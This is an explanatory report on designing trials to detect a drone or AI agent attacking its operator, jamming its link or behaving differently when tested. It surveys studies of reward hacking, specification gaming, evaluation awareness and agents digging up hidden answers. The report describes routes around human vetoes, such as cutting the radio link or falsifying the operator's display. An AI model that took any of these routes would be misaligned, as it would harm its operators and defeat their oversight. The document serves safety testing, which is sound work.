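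*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of software changes. In the later dogfights, the two aircraft flew nose to nose and came within 2,000 feet of each other. The safety pilots never had to use the switch during a dogfight. Colonel James Valpiani, the commandant of the Test Pilot School, said there were "no violations of the training rules", according to The Debrief.

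So engineers can restore a missing rule, and agents will then follow it, at least over a couple of dozen flights. This evidence comes from the programme's own leaders and concerns rules that people had already written down. We can infer little from it about harmful behaviour that nobody has thought to forbid.

Pilots trained by machine learning still produce manoeuvres that nobody listed. In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, in which at least five AI agents flew the X-62A to dodge simulated missiles. Aerospace America reports that the agents mostly behaved as expected but sometimes evaded in ways that a fighter pilot did not recognise. One agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats.

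These agents all operate in narrowly limited settings. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the teams preparing agents for the X-62A worked with fixed observations, actions and tasks, and that the aircraft's experiments covered only air-to-air combat missions.

Recent research agents can be narrower still. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, trained agents for missile fights between two pairs of aircraft. The learned part takes in angles, distances and speed differences between aircraft, and sets only heading and speed. Hand-written code handles collision avoidance and the return to base. Even so, rewarding agents for their individual advantage led them to leave the formation uncovered in early tests. But the inputs don't include an operator, so an agent of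 this design could not learn to target one.

### Agents built on language models

A language model is trained on enormous amounts of text, including descriptions of operators, radio links and chains of command. An agent built on one can use this information when it makes plans, even if no simulation has included those things. It can also write code and run software tools, and its tools determine which systems it can reach. If it has access to the network that carries the vetoes, it might be able to block them without using a weapon.

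A system can also find such a route by planning, in which case Armstrong's 100,000 trials offer no reassurance. *AI Risk Demos* explains that a program which searches through a model of its surroundings can settle on a harmful strategy without ever having tried it, so there are no clumsy early attempts to notice. A program that looks safe and useful while its model leaves out the human overseer may abruptly turn harmful once the model includes the overseer. More computing time could have the same effect by letting the search go deep enough to find the harmful plan. In a weapon, a better map or a faster processor could therefore create the problem even if the scoring rule stayed the same.

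*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reran the 2017 gridworlds with language models. In one grid, a robot has to cross an island without touching the water. The 2017 algorithms learned to do this, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. GPT-5-mini and two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3 scored close to the maximum with no training on the task. Avoiding the water is good behaviour, but the same kind of foresight would also let a model work out what an off switch does before touching one.

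Training also seems to make models more attentive to whoever scores them. 钟 (2026), in *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？*, reports an OpenAI study in which a model was asked for a random odd number and answered 4, after finding leftover data suggesting that the grader rewarded even numbers. The researchers then gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader's preferences, such as which of two harmless coding styles it preferred, and compared how the copies behaved. Across successive versions from a single training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, the difference in behavior grew. It stayed near zero when the beliefs were about users and developers instead of the grader.

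### How often current models game their tasks

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) is the broadest study of the causes. It uses eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. Two were programming exercises, one easy and one hard, in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so a model could pass them all only by writing code to fit the error. In others, a model could log an invalid sale to meet a quota, or invent a summary of an article whose file was empty. Two multiple-choice settings offered a high score for a wrong or harmful answer.

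The last two settings come closest to the drone story, because the model could gain by controlling what people saw or said. An email assistant could hide a message that suggested replacing it with a better assistant. A customer-service agent could avoid sending angry customers the link for rating its work.

Every model gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did it most, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did it least. To isolate the effect of training, the researchers compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four, with relative increases of between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. The researchers suggest this may be because much of the training involved code.

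Letting a model reason for longer raised the rate of gaming slightly overall, though for every model it lowered the rate in at least one setting. Instructions made more difference. When the researchers told models not to use a particular exploit, gaming almost vanished in the sales setting but fell much less in the programming ones. When they allowed models to skip an impossible item, invented summaries dropped below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, at 7 per cent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues add that in real use nobody knows all the exploits to forbid.

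Other tests from 2026 give quite different rates. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and tested seven agents. Their gaming rates ranged from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and five were above 50 per cent. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

Claude models therefore rank best in one study and worst in another. The studies tested different versions on different tasks, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such research, advises against pooling the rates. It also cites a comparison within one model family that fits the finding about training. DeepSeek-V3 gamed a test of tool use 0.6 per cent of the time, and a version with further reinforcement learning did so 13.9 per cent of the time.

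The amount of gaming depends heavily on the task. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), no agent gamed a set of competition mathematics problems, but most runs on a test of calling software functions were flagged. On tasks that could be gamed, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 averaged 1.6 and 0.8 instances of gaming per run, compared with 0.3 and 0.1 for two GPT models.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested models on hard, unfamiliar programming problems in an environment closed against leaks. Nearly every model still tried to get the answer. Models looked through the project's history for the official fix, recovered discarded files from the version-control system's internal storage, and searched the whole file system for a newer copy. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. A drone whose operator keeps refusing its best targets is in a similar position, because it can't earn those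 points honestly.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026) describes a promising change to training that discourages cheating. A reviewer should therefore ask for figures on the exact model in the weapon, since last year's figures may overstate or understate how often it cheats.

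### The sceptics' case and its limits

In 2023 there was a strong argument that the behavior Hamilton described was beyond the systems of the time. The drone would have had to represent that the refusals came from a person, that this person was in a particular place, and that killing them would stop the refusals. It would then have had to calculate that the attack was worth the effort. The air-combat agents of the time represented little beyond two aircraft.

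A system that learns by trial and error, though, does not need to understand these things. A2C understood none of them and still disabled its off switch, because the simulator allowed this and it led to a higher score. The sceptics are right about such a drone as long as its simulator contains no operator, or its weapons cannot reach one. An engineer may unintentionally remove that protection by adding a simulated operator to make training more realistic.

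The argument no longer works against current language models. They know what an operator is, and the coding agents that searched through discarded files took several deliberate steps to get around an obstacle. It is uncertain whether a model would do the same when the step is violent. None of these tests gave a model the chance to injure anyone, and a model that invents a summary might well refuse to bomb a person. Jamming a link or altering what the operator sees on a screen is much closer to what the tests measured, so those routes deserve more concern from reviewers than the attack on the operator that made the headlines.

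These percentages come from office work and programming and vary widely from one test to the next, so they do not carry over to a weapon. They depended on whether the task left an opening, how much reinforcement learning the model had had, and whether anyone had forbidden the particular exploit, and these factors probably matter for weapons too. A reviewer who reports a 20 per cent chance that a drone will attack its operator is making the number up. It is more honest to report which of these conditions hold, and how many simulated missions or how much planning the system would need to find the attack.

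Reviewers should apply the conditions to the whole weapon as well as to its parts. A designer might put a language model in charge of the mission and have it pass targets to a learned flight controller. The controller has no information about the operator, and the language model cannot fire anything, so each would pass review on its own. The combined system has that information and can both plan an attack on the operator and carry it out.

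## Designing trials in which an attack on the operator could appear

A trial can show a drone attacking its operator only if the trial includes an operator, a means of attack and something the drone could gain by attacking. Testers have to build all three into the mission and then watch what the drone does.

### Putting the operator into the simulation

Testers should start by listing the people and equipment that the drone could harm or cut off. One way to do this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends it, among other methods. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and sketch who controls what. They then ask how each command could go wrong. It might not be given, be given when it does harm, come at the wrong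 time, or stop too soon or too late. Finally, they work out what could cause each of these failures.

The commands that matter in the ten-site mission are the operator's four vetoes. A veto can be missing because the operator is dead, the tower is ruined, the signal is blocked or the operator has a misleading picture. A trial that leaves out one of these causes cannot show the drone exploiting it.

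The guidebook cites a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. A team applied STPA after the compulsory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight tests, and found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. Some of these issues were ambiguous procedures for handing control between human and machine. According to the guidebook, the results depend on the analysts' skill and do not include probabilities. STPA also does not calculate trial scores, so its list of issues should be read alongside the scoring arithmetic.

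The simulator should give the operator, the control station, the tower and nearby friendly troops positions on the map, and the drone's weapons should be able to hit them. The radio link should weaken with distance and fail behind hills. Damage must also have realistic effects. If vetoes keep arriving from a station the drone has destroyed, the drone gains nothing by attacking it, and a drone that would attack a real station may leave this one alone. The same is true if the run ends when the operator dies.

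If the drone has a geofence that stops it firing near friendly positions, testers should run the missions with the fence on to learn whether it works. They also have to run them with the fence off to learn whether the drone would fire at its operator if it could.

A drone that trained without a simulated operator will probably not attack the first one it meets, but its developers may train the next version in a simulation that includes one. Testers can find out what behavior the scoring rule would produce by training a spare copy in that simulation and never fielding it. They should train several copies, because one may discover the attack while another never does. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for testing AI-enabled systems, warns that training runs with the same inputs can produce different models.

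### Varying the vetoes

The simulated operator should vary how many strikes it refuses and when. With the 50-point penalty for killing the operator, an attack raises the drone's score only when the operator vetoes more than six of the ten sites. At seven vetoes, an obedient drone earns 30 points and one that kills the operator earns 40. A team that ran every mission with four vetoes might see only good behaviour, and the drone might then attack the first operator who vetoed seven or more sites.

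The timing of the operator's veto also matters, because a veto before take-off gives the drone the whole flight to get around it, while a veto two seconds before weapon release leaves time only to obey or disobey. In some missions, the operator should say nothing for ten minutes, to show whether the drone treats a quiet operator as an absent one.

Testers should assign vetoes to missions at random. If a simulated operator always vetoes sites near villages, and the drone tends to lose contact near villages, testers can't tell whether the veto or the terrain caused the loss of contact. In their gridworld with a supervisor, Leike and colleagues gave the supervisor a 50% chance of being present in each run.

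### A safety measure outside the reward

Each of the gridworlds has two scores. The agent learns from the reward but never sees the second score, the performance function, which records how well it did by the designers' real standards. In one grid, the agent earns its reward for reaching a goal, and a box stands in the way. Pushing the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out again, doesn't reduce the reward but takes 10 points off the hidden score.

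The hidden score for the off-switch grid counts only the runs in which the switch did not stop the agent. An agent that made the detour to disable the switch finishes later than one that went straight to the goal, and so gets a lower score. A weapons tester can similarly detect an attack on the operator by counting the sites destroyed in missions without vetoes. In those missions, an obedient drone destroys all ten sites, while one that starts by attacking the operator destroys nine. This check does not detect a drone that hides behind a ridge, because that drone still destroys all ten.

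A direct record is more dependable, and a simulator can supply one. For every mission it should log:

- any harm to people or equipment on the drone's own side, and each time the drone aims at them;
- every second without radio contact, with the cause;
- every difference between what the drone showed the operator and what was really there.

The safety record is useful only as long as nobody trains the drone on it. Leike and colleagues warn that their off-switch measure could introduce a bias if someone used it as an objective. Developers can do this unintentionally if they see the safety results every week and adjust the drone until the results improve. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers guard against a similar problem with data by keeping an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and withholding it from developers. They could also withhold the safety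 record and the missions behind it, although developers eventually need to know enough about a failure to repair it.

Ordinary technical scores cannot replace these trials. In a report on Pentagon testing, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) cautions that technical measures of a system and its modules may not correlate directly with performance in operations. A drone could recognise missile sites with 99 per cent accuracy and still drop its radio link whenever doing so raised its score.

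### Random sampling and deliberate search

The Department of Defense guidebook lists conditions that testers might vary, including wind, sun angle, vegetation, wildlife, bystanders, enemy action and the number of friendly units. According to the guidebook, the number of possible combinations is in the billions to trillions. For example, twelve conditions with six settings each give 6¹² (about 2.2 billion) combinations, and a million runs would cover less than 0.05 per cent of them.

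For each run, a program can randomly draw new settings for the surroundings and for the drone, such as its sensor noise. The guidebook calls this automatic domain randomization. It produces situations nobody would have thought to write down, but only within the ranges testers have chosen.

*Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) describes a fault that lay outside the usual test conditions. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific when their navigation, their fuel systems and some of their communications failed at the International Date Line. Testers could have varied the weather for years and still missed the fault if no test aircraft crossed the line. Wood, who studies the ethics of war at Ghent University, argues that if every setback brought calls to cancel a project, a manufacturer might be tempted to keep its aircraft away from the line. A drone's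 developers could similarly avoid finding a fault by keeping the number of vetoes in its trials low.

Random sampling also tends to miss failures that need several unlikely conditions at once, such as many vetoes, a nearby ridge and a control station within weapon range. Combinatorial testing, which the Pentagon manual suggests, covers interactions between settings systematically. In the example with twelve conditions, covering every pair of settings takes at least 36 runs, and a good design needs well under 200. Those runs can still miss a failure that depends on three conditions.

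Testers should therefore also search deliberately for failures. The guidebook describes boundary search, in which a program looks for conditions where the system's behaviour changes sharply. If the drone rarely loses contact at six vetoes and often does at seven, the program runs many more missions around that point. A search program can also move the operator, the hills and the targets after each run, keeping the changes that bring the drone's aim closer to the operator.

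The guidebook also recommends adversarial testing, in which simulated enemies probe the system for weaknesses. For this trial, testers should also have a colleague play the drone, using its controls and knowing the scoring rule, and try to get the highest score by any means. They can then build missions for the drone around whatever strategies the colleague finds.

Because a search selects for bad missions, it can prove that a failure exists but not show how common it is. Testers have to estimate the rate from the random runs, so they should keep the two sets of results separate.

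### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the drone attacks its operator in a fraction p of missions and the runs are independent. One run passes without an attack with probability 1 − p, and n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough runs to bring that probability down to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

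n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1 in 100, the right side comes to 298.1, so testers need 299 clean runs to rule it out. They need 2,995 for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. When p is small, the number of runs is close to 3 divided by p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p.

The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were 1 in 100 or higher, at least 95 per cent of trials of this length would have shown an attack. It does not mean that the drone is 95 per cent likely to be safe.

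The result also holds only for the mix of missions that the testers sampled. According to the guidebook, repeating the same conditions reveals little about how a system behaves in others. Suppose a drone attacks in half of all missions with seven or more vetoes and never otherwise, and only one sampled mission in 1,000 has that many. The overall rate is then 1 in 2,000, and 2,995 random runs have a 22 per cent chance of showing no attack. Five missions with seven vetoes each would have a 97 per cent chance of revealing the attack. A unit whose operators refuse most strikes would face a far higher rate than the trial suggested. Testers should therefore apply the formula separately to each group of missions in which an attack would raise the drone's score.

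The runs must also be independent. A thousand missions over the same valley with slightly different winds may provide little more evidence than one. The results apply only to the software that flew the missions. According to the guidebook, if a drone keeps learning after it enters service, test results describe it only as it was when tested.

### Comparing runs with and without vetoes

An attack on the operator would be obvious in the trial record, but a lost radio link could have many innocent causes. Testers therefore need a way to tell an ordinary fault from a drone that has learned to stop receiving commands.

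They can run missions in pairs. Both runs in a pair have the same weather, terrain and targets, and the operator issues vetoes in only one of them. Suppose that in 500 pairs the drone loses its link in 45 of the runs with vetoes and 15 of the runs without. The rates are 9 per cent and 3 per cent, a difference of 0.06, and the rate across all 1,000 runs is 6 per cent. If vetoes made no difference, the gap between two groups of 500 would typically vary by chance by about:

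√(0.06 × 0.94 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.015

Dividing 0.06 by 0.015 gives a z-score of about 4, so the observed gap is about four times the typical chance variation. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about once in 15,000 such trials.

This calculation ignores the pairing by treating the two groups as unrelated. McNemar's test, which is sharper, uses only the pairs in which one run lost the link and the other kept it. If 10 pairs lost the link in both runs, then 35 lost it only in the run with vetoes and 5 lost it only in the run without them. The z-score is then (35 − 5) ÷ √40, or about 4.7.

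The vetoes must somehow have caused the extra losses, because nothing else differed within each pair, but this does not yet prove gaming. A drone that has four sites refused may spend longer searching for others, which gives its radio more time to fail, so testers should also compare losses per hour of flight. The veto messages might also overload a faulty receiver. Testers can check this by running missions in which the operator sends harmless messages of the same length at the same moments.

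The comparison would miss a drone that has learned to cut its link at the start of every mission, before it knows whether any vetoes are coming, because it would lose contact equally often in both halves of each pair. Differential testing, which the Department of Defense manual mentions, could catch it. In this method, testers run similar versions of a system and treat any disagreement between them as a sign of a fault. Here, the second version could be a copy trained under an approval requirement, so that a lost link earns it nothing. Both versions should fly the same missions and receive a yes or a no for every site.

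| Cause of the lost links | Vetoes compared with no messages | Harmless messages compared with none | Original compared with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random radio fault | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Receiver that fails under radio traffic | More losses with vetoes | More losses with messages | No difference |
| Drone cuts the link after a veto | More losses with vetoes | No difference | More losses in the original |
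| Drone cuts the link at the start | No difference | No difference | More losses in the original |

The pairs also help engineers see what happened. If the simulator and the drone's software are repeatable, the two runs are identical until the first message arrives. If the radio is faulty, the drone typically holds its course and the link still drops, whereas a drone that is gaming the veto might turn towards the nearest ridge. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends "cognitive instrumentation", meaning tools built into the system that record what it perceives and plans. Those records could show whether the drone chose the ridge for cover from enemy radar or for some other reason.

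Testers should decide before the trial which outcomes they will compare. If they look at a hundred measures afterwards, about five will differ by more than twice the typical chance variation even when vetoes have no effect.

### From simulation to live flight

Testers can then replace the simulated parts with real ones. The Pentagon calls this live, virtual and constructive testing. Constructive parts exist only as software models, virtual testing often puts real people at simulated equipment, and live testing uses real systems in real places. The guidebook advises testers to start mostly with constructive parts and add virtual and live ones as the system matures.

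After fully simulated trials, the next step should be to bring in a real operator while the drone stays simulated. People hesitate, misread screens and change their minds, but a script does these things only if someone has programmed it to. A simple script also won't be swayed by a doctored picture, so a team that skips this stage will not learn whether the drone can persuade its operator to give up a veto.

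The next step is to fly a real aircraft against simulated targets. If the first real flight also carries the first real weapons, testers will struggle to trace the cause of anything odd they see. The guidebook suggests a progression of stand-ins, from simulated physics to small, cheap drones such as the TigerShark, then the X-62A, and finally the weapon itself. Real radios bring faults that a simulation may lack. A banking aircraft can block its own antenna, which gives a drone a way to lose contact with its operator even when no ridge blocks the signal.

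In the last stage, the drone releases inert weapons, which contain no explosive but can still kill anyone they hit. Any control station within the drone's reach should therefore be an empty decoy. The operator should sit elsewhere, with a separate shutdown system that the drone cannot affect. CNAS wants the Pentagon to adapt its test safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, partly because they pose a different risk to human life than crewed aircraft do. That argument can justify faster testing of many drones, but a trial in which a drone could attack people on the ground needs stricter precautions.

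Live flights will always be too few to establish that the rate of attack is low. Even 21 independent flights without an attack, the number of flights DARPA's programme reported for the X-62A, would rule out only rates above about 13 per cent. Live flights are mainly useful for checking the simulator, which has to supply the thousands of runs needed.

### Tests that reward initiative

Some proposed tests encourage a weapon to depart from its instructions. *Five Giant Leaps for Robotkind* (2016), which Hill and Thompson wrote while at the US Army War College, sets out five benchmarks for autonomous weapons. Two of the benchmarks are directly relevant to Hamilton's story.

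In the spontaneous doctrine test, testers give a robotic system a task it is badly organised or equipped for and let it explore different ways of fighting. Hill and Thompson point to Vietnam, where American forces had early success massing infantry with helicopters. Their enemies responded by avoiding open battle, and the Americans had to change their methods again. Hill and Thompson want machines that can adapt like this on their own.

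In the disciplined initiative test, a team of robots cannot contact its commanders and must decide whether to follow orders that do not fit the situation on the battlefield. The robots might do well by exceeding their orders to achieve more, or by refusing an order that is illegal, immoral or too risky.

Wood applied both tests to the drone story. For a drone tasked with destroying missile sites, a veto is an obstacle, so getting around it is in a sense inventing a new way to fight. Wood calls the attack on the operator clearly a failure, but also sees it as a step towards the abilities that Hill and Thompson want. In this view, finding new methods is good, and designers and testers must make sure that none of them breaks the legal or ethical rules of war.

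Wood is probably right that the same ability can lead a drone to devise a clever tactic or to kill its operator, so how testers score these trials is very important. If they score by missile sites destroyed, a drone that kills its operator will look more inventive than one that doesn't.

Testers can remove that reward by voiding, rather than just reducing, the score of any run in which the drone harms or cuts off its own side. But they can void a run only if they notice what the drone did. In the ten-site mission, an attack earns 90 points if it goes unnoticed and nothing if it is caught, so it scores higher on average than obedience if testers miss it more than two-thirds of the time. Testers therefore need the full safety record here as much as in the other trials.

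It also helps to decide in advance what the drone may change. It can be free to experiment with routes, formations, sensors and the order of attack, but not with the command link, the operator's display or the permission to fire. This limits the range of new tactics somewhat but still allows the kind of change that Hill and Thompson describe in Vietnam.

The disciplined initiative test needs more care because it measures how well a weapon performs when nobody can communicate with it. If developers keep the highest-scoring versions, they may favour drones that do better without an operator. Testers should cut the link themselves, at a moment the drone cannot influence, and give no credit if the drone caused the link to be lost.

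Trial designers could also treat the two kinds of disobedience differently. If a drone wrongly refuses to attack, a commander can often repeat the order or send another weapon, but nobody can undo a strike on a target that the operator has refused. Giving credit for disobedience only when the drone refuses to attack would have a real military disadvantage, because it would sacrifice part of what Hill and Thompson want, which is units that can change their objectives as conditions change. But if the drone may overrule a veto whenever it calculates a greater gain, the operator can no longer rely on the veto to stop an attack.

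### Official guidance and its status

According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the US Department of the Air Force, the Air Force set up its test centre in 1951 partly to standardise testing and reduce an unacceptable rate of aircraft accidents. The centre now tests both crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

According to slides by CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, Pentagon instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it. Two current guidebooks cover developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still working on a system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is dated 27 February 2025 in the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, and the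 autonomy guidebook followed in September.

Manual 5000.101 covers operational testing, which examines how well a system works in realistic military use, and live-fire testing, which examines its lethality and ability to survive attack. Much of the manual would suit a trial of Hamilton's drone. Testers must combine live and simulated elements to explore how the system fails. They must also assess how often it performs unintended tasks and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and document any behaviour that nobody programmed.

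However, the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or other advanced types of AI. The Pentagon plans to update it when test procedures for them mature. Hamilton's drone learned by reinforcement, and a weapon controlled by a language model would use generative AI, so the manual leaves out the two kinds of system most likely to discover that attacking an operator raises their score. The exclusion still appears to be in force. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list from the Department of War (formerly Defense), has entries as recent as July 2026 and shows the manual with its original date of 9 December 2024 and no changes.

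A developer therefore cannot reassure a reviewer by saying that such a drone has met the requirements of 5000.101. The test team can borrow the manual's procedures but must explain why they are adequate for a system the manual excludes. The autonomy guidebook fits better because it covers machine-learning systems in general, but it is only advisory.

Better procedures will need staff and money. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (August 2026), Steckler, who has served as an Army aviation officer, warned the Pentagon against gutting its testing capacity as it tries to adopt AI faster. Steckler argued that such cuts could endanger soldiers and make them less willing to use the technology, and recommended investing in test environments and in red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

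## Checking that behaviour in trials carries over to the field

Even if a drone flies several thousand well-designed trial missions without attacking its operator or dropping its radio link, it may behave differently in the field for reasons unrelated to the number of missions. A reviewer can use the trial results to predict the drone's behaviour in the field only if it behaves the same way in both settings.

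The developers may have trained the drone on the trial scenarios. If the control station stood on the same hill in all of them, the drone may have learned never to fire at that hill, which wouldn't protect an operator stationed elsewhere.

The developers may also have tuned the drone to a metric they knew in advance. Suppose testers record a violation whenever the drone loses contact for more than 30 seconds. After a year of adjustments, the drone never exceeds that limit, but it often loses contact for 25 seconds, which is long enough to miss a veto.

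Or the drone may pick up signs that a trial is under way and behave differently when they are present. Testers can partly tell these causes apart by finding out where the good behaviour stops:

| Cause | Familiar trial missions | New missions in the same simulator | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the trial scenarios | Good | Often bad | Often bad |
| Tuning to a known metric | Good | Good on that metric, possibly bad on others | Good on that metric, possibly bad on others |
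| Recognising the test | Good | Good | Possibly bad |

New missions therefore do little to expose a system that recognises its test, as long as they still look like a test.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The best-documented example of a machine that behaves differently in tests is a car. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits exhaust gases, and manufacturers show in a laboratory that their cars meet the limits. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software on certain diesel models that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

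In a laboratory emissions test, a car's driven wheels turn on rollers while the driver follows a published speed schedule and doesn't need to steer. EPA's notice of violation to Volkswagen, dated 18 September 2015, listed steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and atmospheric pressure among the inputs the software used to detect a test. A car has ordinary reasons to measure most of these, so the sensors would not have looked suspicious.

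The evidence came from a small road study at West Virginia University for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments on three diesel cars and drove them on motorways, in cities and up and down hills in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). Slides from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), identify the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

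The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre. On rollers at the California regulator's laboratory, the Jetta emitted 0.022 grams and the Passat 0.016, so both passed. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, or roughly 30 to 70 times as much as in the laboratory, and the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit.

Thompson and colleagues had checked the cars for fault codes and found none. They also measured with warm engines, which normally run cleaner than cold ones, so this should if anything have improved the road results. But the BMW, which otherwise stayed at or below the limit, exceeded it about tenfold on the hilly route. A gap between laboratory and road results therefore doesn't prove that there is a switch in the software. Thompson and colleagues measured the gap but did not establish its cause, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars.

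Better laboratory instruments or more laboratory runs would have given the same clean result, because the software would have received the same signals each time. Those signals changed on the road, where somebody was steering and the speed depended on traffic. An easy road test could still have missed the problem. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the Passat's emissions averaged six times the limit but met it on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour.

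People wrote Volkswagen's switch into the software, whereas the drone in Hamilton's story learned to attack its operator. Investigators can look for a written switch in the code, and somebody at the company knows it is there. A learned response may be spread across millions of numerical settings, and the developer may not know it exists. Even simple agents can learn such a response. In the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, they learned to take a forbidden shortcut only when the supervisor was away.

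### How often AI models recognise a test

Most of the evidence on learned systems comes from language models. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of test runs and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. On an earlier benchmark, Needham and colleagues (2025) reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

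In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had the company's GPT-5.2 model classify its own records. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the runs in every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Chinese models seem to be catching up. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that they went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

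More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise, up to a point. The UK government's AI Security Institute recreated the working environment of a real coding assistant and ran tasks based on how its own staff used the assistant. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that models could barely tell these runs from real ones. Shown one of each, the best model was right 62 per cent of the time. But the models could still pick out the tests when the task gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research.

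Souly and colleagues explain this by separating the environment from the task. Testers can copy an environment, but some tasks look like tests however well they are staged. That matters less if the same tasks occur in real use, because the model will be just as likely to classify them as tests there, and the trial will still represent the field.

Testers cannot rely on a model's output to show whether it has recognised a test. Souly and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3 per cent of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 per cent. Opus may have recognised tests just as often but mentioned them less. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal signals that distinguished tests from real conversations in all six openly available models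 they examined. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to a set of test questions gave no sign of this. The news site Forkast reports that the independent evaluator Apollo Research found explicit test awareness in 43 per cent of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16 per cent of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or just mentioned them less often.

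### How far recognition changes behaviour

A model can detect a test without changing its behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some safety evaluations. The size and even the direction of the effect are less clear.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports one of the larger effects, from a quick outside experiment. peralice gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's use of the shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used one task, and peralice calls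 the work very tentative, but a tester who saw only the 7 per cent figure would badly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 took the shortcut without the line.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how agents on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its performance substantially, and an incorrect purpose shifted it in the opposite direction from the correct one.

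These results may be compatible. peralice's extra line mentioned behaviour, so it also hinted at the purpose of the test. If knowing the purpose is what matters, testers should worry less about whether a drone can recognise a trial and more about whether it can infer that the trial concerns how it treats the operator.

Anthropic's internal measurements suggest that awareness of being tested increasingly influences its models' choices. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, readings from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company doesn't report whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much. Without that information, readers can't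 correct the safety results for the effect of test awareness.

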